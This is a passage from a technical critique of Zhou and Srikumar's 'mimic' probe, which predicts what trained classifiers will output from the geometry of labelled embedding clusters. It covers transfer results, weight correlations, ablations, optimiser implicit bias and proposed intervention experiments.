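Zhou and Srikumar fitted one set of weights for the mimic to 20,000 interpolated points, 2,000 from each of ten training settings. The settings combined five tasks (preposition roles, preposition functions, part-of-speech tags and the two TREC tasks) with both sizes of RoBERTa. The researchers then tested the mimic on embeddings from DistilBERT and from ELMo, which was trained to predict neighbouring words. SciERC provides two of the new tasks, classifying phrases in scientific abstracts and classifying the relations between those phrases. CoNLL04 and SemEval also concern relations, and ATIS consists of questions about air travel.

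The last four columns show each method's test accuracy in per cent. Zhou and Srikumar fitted the mimic's weights once but trained the other methods separately for each setting.

| Task | Labels | Representation | Mimic | Linear probe | Nearest neighbour | Average task-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC phrases | 6 | ELMo | 76.62 | 77.57 | 75.67 | 74.54 |
| | | DistilBERT | 74.96 | 78.46 | 73.18 | 77.82 |
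| CoNLL04 relations | 5 | ELMo | 96.45 | 96.45 | 96.92 | 96.65 |
| | | DistilBERT | 94.31 | 94.78 | 87.67 | 95.29 |
| SciERC relations | 7 | ELMo | 74.64 | 76.49 | 71.15 | 74.84 |
| | | DistilBERT | 77.10 | 79.26 | 68.78 | 77.23 |
| SemEval relations | 19 | ELMo | 74.35 | 76.26 | 70.30 | 76.36 |
| | | DistilBERT | 75.52 | 78.98 | 71.51 | 77.62 |
| ATIS questions | 26 | ELMo | 95.07 | 93.61 | 90.48 | 94.80 |
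| | | DistilBERT | 93.39 | 91.04 | 90.59 | 92.79 |

The mimic beats the nearest-neighbour baseline in nine of the ten cases, the average classifier in three and the linear probe in two. Its one loss to the nearest-neighbour baseline is on CoNLL04, by two of 422 test examples. Its average lead over that baseline is 3.6 points, compared with 0.3 points when each mimic was trained and tested on the same setting, so the transferred weights do more than pick the closest label.

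The mimic's accuracy differs from the average classifier's by 1.1 points on average, against 1.5 points in the same-setting test. The preposition functions account for most of the 1.5, and without them the figure is 0.7, so the smaller difference doesn't show that transfer improves a mimic. To measure how much transfer hurts a mimic, a researcher would have to fit a separate mimic to each of the ten new settings and compare it with the transferred one. These figures also compare only accuracies, which put bounds on how often the mimic agrees with the classifiers but don't give the actual rate.

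Text classification appears in both training (TREC) and testing (ATIS). The mimic outperforms the linear probe only twice, both times on ATIS, where its average gap from the task-classifiers is 0.4 points. The gap is 1.3 points on the phrases and relations, which are new kinds of task.

Every test case changed both the dataset and the representation, so the individual results are hard to explain. On SciERC phrases, the mimic is 2.08 points above the average classifier with ELMo and 2.86 points below it with DistilBERT. Testing RoBERTa on the new datasets, and ELMo and DistilBERT on the old ones, would separate the two effects. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a cleaner design for a related question. It changes either the benchmark or the programming language, and it splits the coding problems so that none is used for training in one language and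 testing in another.

The new representations also have the same sizes as the old ones. DistilBERT has 768 dimensions, like RoBERTa-base, and ELMo has 1,024, like RoBERTa-large. The features can be computed in any number of dimensions, but the transfer test doesn't show whether the weights would still work for embeddings with 100 or 8,000 dimensions.

### What "zero-shot" means here

The transferred mimic still needs a full labelled training set for the new task. For SemEval, DirectProbe forms the clusters from 8,000 examples with gold labels, and only the 60 weights come from elsewhere. Zhou and Srikumar nevertheless call the mimic a "zero-shot probe", a term that usually implies that a method needs no labelled examples.

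Much of the adaptation to the new task happens in the features, because the merging features contain the predictions of linear SVMs fitted to the new gold labels. Weights that favour the SVMs' answer would work reasonably well on almost any task. A useful control would replace the fitted weights with crude ones, such as +1 for each closeness feature and −1 for each hyperplane change. If the crude weights transferred equally well, the result would be due more to the choice of features than to anything the mimic had learned from the 1,010 classifiers.

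Other methods move a probe to a new model without new labels. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to detect properties such as toxicity. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and a second model, Mistral-7B, and used the paired vectors to align the directions the probes use. On Mistral, the AUROC of the five main probes ranged from 0.67 for jailbreak attempts to 0.97 for sentiment. The jailbreak and sentiment probes had both scored about 0.97 on Qwen. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each vector by its angles to a fixed set of anchor examples, so one probe can run on models of different sizes, though transfer is weak in some cases.

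These methods transfer a particular property, such as toxicity, from one model to another, and they need inputs that both models have processed. A mimic needs no shared inputs and can switch to an unrelated set of labels, but someone has to supply them.

### How similar the separately learned weights are

Zhou and Srikumar also compared the weights of the ten mimics that they had fitted to one setting each. They report correlations from 0.58 to 0.97 with an average of 0.80, though the lowest value in their full table is 0.57. Their average apparently includes each mimic's correlation of 1 with itself. The 45 distinct pairs average 0.77:

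| Pairs of mimics | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both fitted with RoBERTa-base | 10 | 0.87 |
| Both fitted with RoBERTa-large | 10 | 0.79 |
| One with each model, on different tasks | 20 | 0.74 |
| One with each model, on the same task | 5 | 0.69 |

The mimics' weights seem to depend more on the representation than on the task. Mimics for the same task in the two RoBERTas are no more alike than mimics for different tasks, and the lowest correlation is between the two mimics for preposition functions. The highest correlation, 0.97, is between the mimics for preposition roles and preposition functions in RoBERTa-base, but this is weak evidence of a universal pattern because the two tasks label the same 4,282 embeddings.

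A correlation also ignores the overall size of the weights. If a second mimic's weights were ten times the first's, their correlation would be 1, but a 60–40 prediction from the first would become 98–2 from the second. Two mimics with highly correlated weights can therefore predict very different amounts of disagreement among the classifiers, and comparing their accuracy wouldn't show the difference either.

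### A test with few labelled examples

A transferred mimic could be useful when labels are scarce, because its weights are already fixed, while a linear probe has to learn thousands of weights from those labels. Zhou and Srikumar compared the two on subsets of the training data, drawing 50 random samples at each size. They report averages but don't specify which tasks the averages cover.

| Share of the training data | Mimic's lead over the linear probe (points) |
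|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 2% and 3% | 0.7 |
| 4% | 0.9 |
| 5% and 6% | 0.8 |
| 7% to 9% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.4 |

The lead is statistically significant at 2% to 9% of the data, but it is always less than one point. The significance test accounts for sampling variation within these tasks and does not establish whether the lead would appear on others. The small lead at 1% may come from the mimic's rule of ignoring clusters with a single example. One per cent of the preposition data is 43 examples for 47 roles, so most clusters would have only one example and be ignored.

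### Equivalent models with different distances

Lee and Kondor prove that if two language models give identical outputs for every input, then, under certain conditions, an affine map turns one model's final-layer embeddings into the other's. An affine map multiplies every embedding by the same matrix and adds the same vector.

The core of the proof is short. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the two models' final embeddings of the input $x$, each with $d$ coordinates, and let $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ be the matrices that turn them into output scores. Identical scores mean that

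$$\Lambda_B h_B(x)=\Lambda_A h_A(x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

If $\Lambda_B$ has rank $d$, no two embeddings produce the same scores, and some matrix $\Lambda_B^{+}$ recovers the embedding from them. Multiplying both sides by it gives

$$h_B(x)=\Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A\,h_A(x)=M\,h_A(x)$$

with the same $M$ for every input. If $\Lambda_A$ also has rank $d$, the argument works in the other direction too, so $M$ is invertible as long as the embeddings span all $d$ dimensions. Constants in the output layer can add a shift $t$, which makes the map affine.

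Clusters that are linearly separable remain so under any invertible affine map $h_A \mapsto Mh_A + t$. If the weights $w$ and constant $b$ separate two clusters of $h_A$, then the weights $w'=(M^{-1})^{\top}w$ and constant $b'=b-w'^{\top}t$ give every example the same score in the new space. But the map can change distances, and therefore which centroid is nearest to a point. For example, if one label's centroid is at (0, 0), another's is at (4, 1) and a new point is at (1, 1), the point is 1.41 from the first centroid and 3 from the second. Multiplying every second coordinate by ten moves the second centroid to (4, 10) and the point to (1, 10). The point is now 10.05 from the first centroid and 3 from the second, so the second is nearest.

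Only three of the mimic's 60 features keep their values under every such map: a cluster's share of the training examples, whether the point lies inside the cluster's hull, and whether a merger causes an overlap. The other 57 involve distances or angles, which the map can change. It can also change which ten clusters are nearest to the point.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer's vectors in trained image networks by an invertible matrix and adjusted the output weights to compensate, which left every prediction unchanged. He then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, before and after. The average overlap was 0.72 for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This measure divides the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number that appear on either list, so 0.72 corresponds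 to replacing about 1.6 of the ten neighbours, or 16%, rather than the 28% Cain infers.

Cain chose these matrices himself, and independently trained models might differ less. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared image and language models after correcting for chance similarity, estimated by shuffling the pairing between the two models' embeddings. The models agreed to a significant extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) extends this result from small neighbourhoods to the overall structure. The order of a mimic's clusters by distance may therefore carry over to a new model better than the distances themselves.

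Lee and Kondor's theorem shows that a model's outputs cannot determine the distances between its embeddings. A rule stated in distances can therefore hold for every version of a model that gives the same outputs only if the task-classifiers change along with the distances. The theorem covers only the final layer, and it doesn't apply directly to RoBERTa, ELMo and DistilBERT because their outputs differ.

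### Trained classifiers depend on scale too

The classifier with the adjusted weights $w'$ gives the same predictions after a stretch, but a classifier retrained on the stretched embeddings may not. In the example, suppose each centroid is the only training example of its label. The max-margin boundary then runs midway between the two centroids, so the trained classifier gives the new point the first label before the stretch and the second label after it. The nearest-centroid rule makes the same switch.

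Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how this works in general. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along their $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. A max-margin classifier minimises the squared length of its weight vector, which equals

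$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

For the same influence on the scores, a direction with a variance of 100 therefore needs a squared weight a hundredth as large as a direction with a variance of 1. The classifier is biased towards directions in which the embeddings vary widely, even if other directions separate the labels more reliably. A penalty on large weights has the same effect in logistic regression. Larsson (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, notes that regularised models are often sensitive to the scale of their inputs.

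This is a good defense of Zhou and Srikumar, because they trained new task-classifiers on every representation. If a stretch changes the distances and the classifiers in the same way, a mimic that relies on distances can still predict the outputs. They could check this by stretching the RoBERTa embeddings, retraining the classifiers, recomputing the features and applying the mimic's old weights. Some classifiers would not change with the stretch. For example, a decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time splits the data the same way however much a coordinate is stretched.

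Whitening would remove the dependence on scale by rescaling the embeddings to have the same variance in every direction, which determines all distances between them. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that, for two equally common labels in a whitened space, the linear probe that minimizes squared error has the same direction as the line between the centroids. The task-classifiers would also have to be trained on the whitened embeddings. If only the mimic's features used them, the mimic would lose information about scale that helps predict classifiers trained on the original embeddings.

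With few examples per dimension, whitening can also magnify directions that contain mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

### One optimiser, one kind of classifier

The merging features rely on the Euclidean max-margin hyperplane being a good guide to what a classifier learns. Whether this holds depends partly on the optimiser. On separable data, plain gradient descent approaches that hyperplane. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, the basis of AdamW, can approach a different one, which has the widest margin when the limit is on the largest absolute weight instead of the sum of squared weights.

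The two solutions can classify the same point differently. Suppose TIME has one training example at (3, 1) and LOCUS has one at (−3, −1). The Euclidean solution scores a point by $3x_1+x_2$, and the other solution by $x_1+x_2$, with positive scores meaning TIME. A new point at (−1, 2) scores −1 under the first and +1 under the second, so the first classifies it as LOCUS and the second as TIME.

The outcome also depends on Adam's settings. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites proofs that Adam does reach the Euclidean solution if its step formula includes a fixed positive constant to prevent division by numbers close to zero. Standard software includes this constant. But these proofs apply to linear classifiers trained indefinitely, unlike most of Zhou and Srikumar's classifiers.

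The similar weights of the mimics may therefore partly reflect the optimiser and loss that all the task-classifiers share. Testing a mimic on task-classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, on decision trees, or on image or sound data would be a stronger test of universality than using another English dataset. Avidan and colleagues found that a centroid rule works to some extent across such models, but Zhou and Srikumar did not test a mimic on them.

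### Predicting failure on shifted data

Several studies from 2026 use geometry to predict how well a model will perform on data unlike its training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with varied learning rates, weight penalties, optimisers and random seeds. All reached 88% to 95% accuracy on the test images. Chou and colleagues then froze the embeddings and fitted linear probes to classes the networks had never seen, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Accuracy on the new classes varied widely and was lower for networks whose CIFAR-10 classes occupied fewer effective dimensions, which suggests these networks had discarded variation needed for the new classes.

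Chou and colleagues next examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older version and a newer, more accurate one. For each architecture, they used the geometry of the ImageNet classes to predict which version would do better on nine other datasets. This gave a clear prediction for the 14 architectures in the results table and was right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. They compare this with 37% for choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

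Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%), and the geometric measures were right in only seven more. All seven came from one architecture, because the measures picked the older version for the other 13. The measures also failed to predict accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) compared saved versions of a network from different stages of training on CIFAR-10. They linked each embedding to its nearest neighbours in the same class and measured the complexity of the resulting graphs. Complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted images, and a measure of neighbourhood overlap had a correlation of +0.68. Simpler quantities correlated with accuracy at least as strongly, at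 −0.91 for the average length of the embeddings and +0.93 for how unevenly they spread across directions.

Accuracy generally improves during training, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily over the same period will correlate with it in such a comparison. On the CIFAR data, the complexity measure selected the most accurate saved version, at 89.75%, but this was simply the last one, from epoch 199. The overlap measure selected the version from epoch 60, with 71.25% accuracy.

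*TabMF* (2026) represents a whole tabular dataset as one embedding. Across nine tasks, the distance between the embeddings of the original and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average loss of accuracy, but that is too few tasks to rank this method against other methods.

Language models provide the clearest counter-evidence. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of text and training settings. They measured the geometry of the output matrix, mainly how evenly it uses its dimensions, and also examined the final-layer embeddings. None of the measures reliably predicted performance. A model's loss on shifted text closely followed its loss on ordinary text, while the geometry largely reflected choices such as batch size. However, these measures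 describe a whole matrix or layer, not the positions of labelled clusters.

All these studies predict a model's overall accuracy or loss, not its output for a given input. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* uses a language model's internal vectors, among other signals, to predict whether an individual output program is correct, but it does not predict which program the model will write.

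Zhou and Srikumar's transfer test doesn't cover shifted data either, because the clusters and the test examples in each setting come from the same dataset. A researcher could apply the clusters and the 1,010 classifiers from the online reviews to prepositions from legal or medical text. Comparing the mimic with the classifiers would require no new gold labels.

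## What the weights and ablations show about the decision process

A mimic computes weighted sums, so its 60 weights show which features raise a label's probability and which lower it. Zhou and Srikumar infer from the weights of their transferred mimic that classifiers favour nearby clusters but avoid a label if adding the point to its cluster would move the separating surface far. The weights broadly fit this description, though several are misleading when read individually. It is much less certain that the classifiers' own process resembles the mimic's.

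### The ten largest weights

| Feature of a candidate cluster | Weight |
|---|---|
| Hyperplane change facing the nearest cluster | −12.19 |
| Hyperplane change facing the second nearest | −8.33 |
| Largest hyperplane change | −8.17 |
| Hyperplane change facing the third nearest | −6.44 |
| Hyperplane change facing the fourth nearest | −6.31 |
| Merger causes an overlap | +5.77 |
| Closeness to the centroid | +5.72 |
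| Hyperplane change facing the fifth nearest | −4.93 |
| Hyperplane change facing the sixth nearest | −3.97 |
| Closeness to the hull | +3.86 |

"Hyperplane change" here means the weight change $h_{ij}$. The two closeness weights favour near clusters, and the seven negative weights penalise mergers that disturb the layout. Zhou and Srikumar point out that a nearest-neighbour probe cannot capture this penalty.

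The weight of +5.77 looks like a mistake. If adding a point to a cluster makes that cluster overlap another, no flat boundary that separates the two clusters can give the point the first cluster's label, yet the mimic adds 5.77 to that label's score.

The explanation is that the overlap feature never acts alone. Whenever a merger causes an overlap with one of the ten nearest clusters, the hyperplane change facing that cluster is 1 by convention, and so is the largest hyperplane change. The published weights then add up as follows:

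| The merger overlaps | Sum of weights | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest cluster | 5.77 − 12.19 − 8.17 | −14.59 |
| The second nearest | 5.77 − 8.33 − 8.17 | −10.73 |
| The third nearest | 5.77 − 6.44 − 8.17 | −8.84 |
| The sixth nearest | 5.77 − 3.97 − 8.17 | −6.37 |

Four features with unpublished weights also reach 1 in an overlap. Each of those weights is at most 3.86 in absolute value, so they could cancel the −14.59 only if all four were positive and close to that limit.

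Because the published weight is positive, a possible merger can still score worse than an impossible one. For example, if a merger leaves the hyperplane's direction unchanged but narrows the gap to the nearest cluster to a tenth of its width, the hyperplane change is 0.82, and the two weights that apply to it contribute −16.66. The fit may have produced the positive weight because an interpolated point often causes overlaps with several clusters at once, and the separate penalties would otherwise add up to too much.

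The hyperplane weights also favor near clusters, so part of what looks like sensitivity to moving boundaries is a ranking by distance. A candidate has no hyperplane facing itself, so the nearest cluster never incurs the −12.19 penalty, the second nearest never incurs the −8.33, and so on. If every merger changed every hyperplane by the same amount $h$, the nearest cluster would still score $3.86h$ more than the second nearest and $8.22h$ more than the sixth.

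A large weight can also have a small effect if its feature hardly varies. In the idealised case of two roles with 93 mutually perpendicular embeddings each, the hyperplane change from adding a new embedding to either role is about 0.04, provided the change is spread evenly over the coordinates, so its weight of −12.19 contributes only about −0.4. A more useful table would multiply each weight by the difference in its feature between the winning label and the runner-up, averaged over real test examples.

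### Removing groups of features

Zhou and Srikumar also tested the three groups of features by leaving out one group at a time. The table shows the resulting change in the transferred mimic's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Representation | Without cluster-only features | Without distance features | Without merging features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC phrases | ELMo | +2.08 | −8.55 | −0.42 |
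| | DistilBERT | +2.02 | −4.81 | −3.03 |
| CoNLL04 relations | ELMo | 0.00 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| | DistilBERT | −0.24 | +0.95 | −6.16 |
| SciERC relations | ELMo | −5.65 | −1.95 | −2.87 |
| | DistilBERT | −6.98 | −3.08 | −8.11 |
| SemEval relations | ELMo | −0.15 | −2.32 | −3.35 |
| | DistilBERT | −0.33 | −1.69 | −8.35 |
| ATIS questions | ELMo | −0.90 | −1.23 | −5.71 |
| | DistilBERT | −1.01 | −2.13 | −41.10 |

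Removing the merging features causes an average drop of 7.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the distance features and 1.1 for the cluster-only features. The average drop for merging is 4.2 points without the extreme result for ATIS with DistilBERT. The merging features matter more with DistilBERT than with ELMo on all five tasks, so their usefulness depends on the representation as well as the labels.

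The 41-point fall on ATIS with DistilBERT is poor evidence that classifiers rely on merging costs. Zhou and Srikumar traced it to the mimic without merging features, which penalises large clusters and rewards near ones. ATIS is highly unbalanced, and with DistilBERT most test questions are nearest to the largest cluster. They are not near enough to outweigh the size penalty, so the mimic picks the second nearest cluster instead. With ELMo, the questions are near enough to outweigh the penalty.

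For example, suppose the mimic multiplies a cluster's share of the training examples by −4 and its closeness by 6. A cluster with 75% of the examples then starts 2.92 points behind a rival with 2%. If the large cluster is at distance 10 from the question and the rival is at 10.5, the large cluster's advantage in closeness adds only 1.47 points, and it loses. With the rival at 12, that advantage grows to 4.57 points, and the large cluster wins.

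Removing the merging features lowers the mimic's accuracy on ATIS with DistilBERT by 41 points, to 52.3%. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which also lacks these features, reaches 90.6%, 2.8 points below the full mimic. Most of the drop therefore comes from a size penalty that the mimic learned on other tasks and that suits ATIS badly. A mimic fitted to ATIS would probably have avoided this error.

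The ablations also conflict with one conclusion Zhou and Srikumar draw from the weights. The mean distance between a cluster's examples has a weight close to zero, so they infer that a cluster's own properties do not affect the predictions. But that distance is only one of 13 cluster-only features. Removing all 13 lowers the mimic's score on the SciERC relations by 5.65 and 6.98 points, or about 55 and 68 of the 974 test examples. The near-zero weight supports only the narrower conclusion that the mimic makes little use of how spread out a cluster is. The cluster's size and its distances from other clusters may still affect the predictions.

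Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge, when discussing the ablations, that SciERC relations depend heavily on the cluster-only features. But this holds more clearly for ELMo than for DistilBERT, where removing the merging features hurts prediction more.

On SciERC phrases, removing the cluster-only features raises accuracy by about 2 points, so what the mimic learned elsewhere about clusters hurt its accuracy there. All these figures measure accuracy against the gold labels, so a feature could make the mimic agree more with the classifiers, including on their errors, and still appear harmful in the table because it lowers accuracy.

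### Why margins might predict trained classifiers

The merging features describe max-margin hyperplanes, but no task-classifier was explicitly trained to maximise a margin. A theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to expect a connection between these hyperplanes and the trained classifiers. If a hyperplane can separate two groups of examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss, which has no explicit margin term, gradually turns a linear classifier towards the max-margin solution.

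On separable data the loss has no minimum. Scaling up a weight vector that already separates the groups always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit, and only their direction settles. For large scores, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the score for its correct label. If two examples have scores of 2 and 4, the one with the lower score pulls about 7 times as hard. After the weights have tripled, the scores are 6 and 12, and it pulls about 400 times as hard. The examples closest to the boundary come to determine its direction, and these are the support vectors of an SVM. Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps

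$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin weight vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every separable dataset. Since $\log t$ grows forever, $\hat w$ eventually dominates, whatever the starting point.

The direction converges extremely slowly because its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps.

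With more than two labels and the cross-entropy loss, the limit is a joint SVM, which minimizes the combined squared length of all the weight vectors while keeping each example's correct score at least 1 above every other score. This differs from the separate SVMs for pairs of clusters in the merging features. For example, if TIME, LOCUS and CIRCUMSTANCE have one example each, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the pairwise boundaries around TIME are the lines $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$, so the point (0.45, 0.5) belongs to TIME. In the joint SVM with unpenalized constants, the boundary between TIME and LOCUS is $2x_1+0.5x_2=1$. The left side equals 1.15 at this point, so the joint SVM labels it LOCUS. Even a linear classifier that trained forever could therefore disagree with the SVMs that the mimic uses.

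### Whether the task-classifiers meet the conditions

| Condition of the theorem | The 1,010 task-classifiers |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can fit all the training labels | Plausible for preposition roles, where every pair of roles is separable |
| Logistic or cross-entropy loss | Met |
| Linear model | Met by 10 |
| Plain gradient descent | Not met, since all use AdamW |
| Very long training | Not met, with at most 50 iterations |

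Later work does not require a linear model. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises Lyu and Li's result that homogeneous networks trained by gradient descent approach solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number $z$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $z$. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing in image networks after the training error had reached zero.

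Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and no bias terms are homogeneous, but the 600 of the 1,010 task-classifiers that use sigmoid, tanh or ELU units are not. The margin in these results is also relative to the size of the network's weights and need not correspond to a distance between embeddings.

AdamW is a more serious difficulty. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which can lead to a different kind of margin. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam on a small two-dimensional dataset, and after two million passes it had not reached the Euclidean max-margin solution that gradient descent approached.

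Gronich and Vardi show that the solution Adam reaches also depends on the learning rate schedule and the network's depth. With a constant learning rate, homogeneous networks with two hidden layers maximise a weighted margin whose weighting depends on the course of training. This happens because the loss falls so fast that Adam's running averages keep their earlier proportions, which can differ between random starts. Gronich and Vardi also prove that, for deep linear networks, no single convex measure of weight size, including any squared norm, describes the outcome of every run. With one hidden layer or none, Adam favours the margin defined by the largest absolute weight, provided the gradients settle into a stable direction that involves every weight.

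This analysis leaves out weight decay and uses all the examples at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that with one example per step, Adam ended closer to the Euclidean solution than with the full dataset. The task-classifiers used batches of 128, between these extremes.

Xie and Li (2024) include weight decay in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. They prove that if AdamW converges on the full dataset, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with no weight larger in magnitude than the inverse of the decay factor. With a factor of 0.01, a common default, this limit is 100. If the 50 iterations are passes through the data, a classifier for preposition roles takes about 1,700 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, each step usually changes a weight by at most about 0.001, so a weight can move about 1.7 in total, and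 training stops long before the limit could matter.

Training approaches the other limits just as slowly. Halving the error in direction that remains after 1,700 steps of gradient descent would take about 2.9 million steps in total. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10. After 50 passes through the training images, it still misclassified 4% of them and 12.4% of new images. After 4,000 passes, its error on new images had fallen to 8.9%.

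The start of training may explain classifiers that stop early better than the limit of training does. If a linear classifier starts with all weights at zero, every example has equal weight in the first step of gradient descent. With two groups of equal size, that step points along the difference between their centroids. The direction then turns gradually towards the max-margin solution. A classifier that stops before reaching it would depend partly on centroids and partly on margins, which would be consistent with a mimic that has large weights on both. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so this account is only a hypothesis for the task-classifiers.

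### Matching outputs without sharing the process

The ten linear classifiers only multiply and add, so their decision process is known without a mimic. The mimic refits SVMs, which is a different process even if it gives all the same answers.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between weak and strong equivalence from cognitive science. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. In Zenon Pylyshyn's original sense, they are strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. A perfect mimic of a task-classifier would be only weakly equivalent to it.

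Zhou and Srikumar's mimic has only sixty weights, too few to store the answers to the five new datasets on which it remained accurate. A compact rule that holds on new data can be useful without describing a mechanism. It may also help explain training, because the layout of the labelled clusters is a reasonable part of why a classifier has the weights it has, even though the classifier no longer has access to those clusters when it labels a new point.

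However, a predictor that works on new tasks may not use the same process as the system it predicts. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts those choices when the instructions are missing or misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions' meaning.

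Networks trained on the same task can also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between words) that could carry the answer to a task. One head was enough in one run and five were needed in another, though the accuracies were similar, at 99% and 97%.

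They also built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities after a set delay. Input-output trials at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many are run, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. A mimic that learns only from the pooled outputs of the 1,010 task-classifiers cannot detect such internal differences either.

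### When simplified models stop matching

A model that imitates another model's outputs through a different process can fail on unfamiliar inputs without warning. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on strings of nested brackets and then simplified part of their attention mechanism. A version with only four dimensions gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training, but it often differed from the original on new patterns, where the original remained almost perfect.

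Simplifying the model could also make it look more capable than it was, not only less capable. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend to a single position at a time, the simplified version matched the original except on inputs nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a network trained to imitate another can learn the wrong mechanism. The original network computes the absolute value of each input number. Olah trained a replacement to reproduce its outputs with as few active units as possible. The replacement normally learned the same computation, but when one input made up 5% of the training data, it added a unit, absent from the original, that detected this input and produced the memorised answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*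 reports a related failure in a logic network, where the replacement turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

Testing outputs on unusual inputs doesn't necessarily distinguish between subcircuits that give the same answers on ordinary ones. The forum post *how far can observation take us* describes a network with two hidden layers of two units that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that every possible subcircuit can be listed, and several gave perfect answers on their own. Adding noise to the inputs or enlarging them did not single out one subcircuit. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another on enlarged ones.

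Olah's partial remedy is to match both the outputs and how they respond to small changes in the input. In the toy network, this largely removed the memorising unit. The same requirement could apply to a mimic, so that its probabilities shift as the classifiers' predictions do when an embedding moves slightly.

### Moving points to separate distance from merging cost

Distance and merging cost usually rise together, so ordinary test examples rarely show which of them the classifiers' outputs follow. An intervention would move a point so that one changes and the other stays fixed. The plane example from the feature calculations, with cluster A at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and cluster B at (3, 1) and (3, 11), allows both kinds of move:

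| Point | Distance to A's hull | Distance to B's hull | Merging into A | Merging into B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2.5) | 2.50 | 1.00 | Overlap | No change |
| (7, 2.5) | 2.69 | 4.00 | Overlap | No change |
| (6.5, 2.45) | 2.50 | 3.50 | Overlap | No change |
| (3, −2.5) | 2.50 | 3.50 | No change | Overlap |

Moving from (4, 2.5) to (7, 2.5) makes A the nearest cluster but doesn't change any merging cost. A classifier that followed distance would switch from B to A, while one that followed merging cost would stay with B. Moving from (6.5, 2.45) to (3, −2.5) swaps the merging costs but doesn't change either hull distance, so only the classifier that followed merging cost would switch from B to A.

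Logic alone settles these four cases for linear classifiers, because overlaps leave them no choice. Any straight line that separates A from B gives the first three points to B and the last to A. On real prepositions most mergers are possible, so the result is open. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Take a test preposition and its two nearest clusters, and compute its distances to both hulls and both centroids.
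2. Compute the three merging changes for each of the two possible mergers.
3. Search for a short displacement that alters the four distances but not the six merging changes.
4. Search for another that alters the merging changes but not the distances.
5. As a control, find a displacement of the same length that leaves all ten numbers as they were.
6. Record what share of the 1,010 classifiers predicts each label before and after every move.

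Suitable displacements should usually exist, because there are 768 coordinates to adjust and only ten numbers to control. The displacements need to stay within the range of real embeddings, since a classifier's response to an extreme vector may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A large response to the control displacement would mean that the classifiers depend on something that neither set of features measures.

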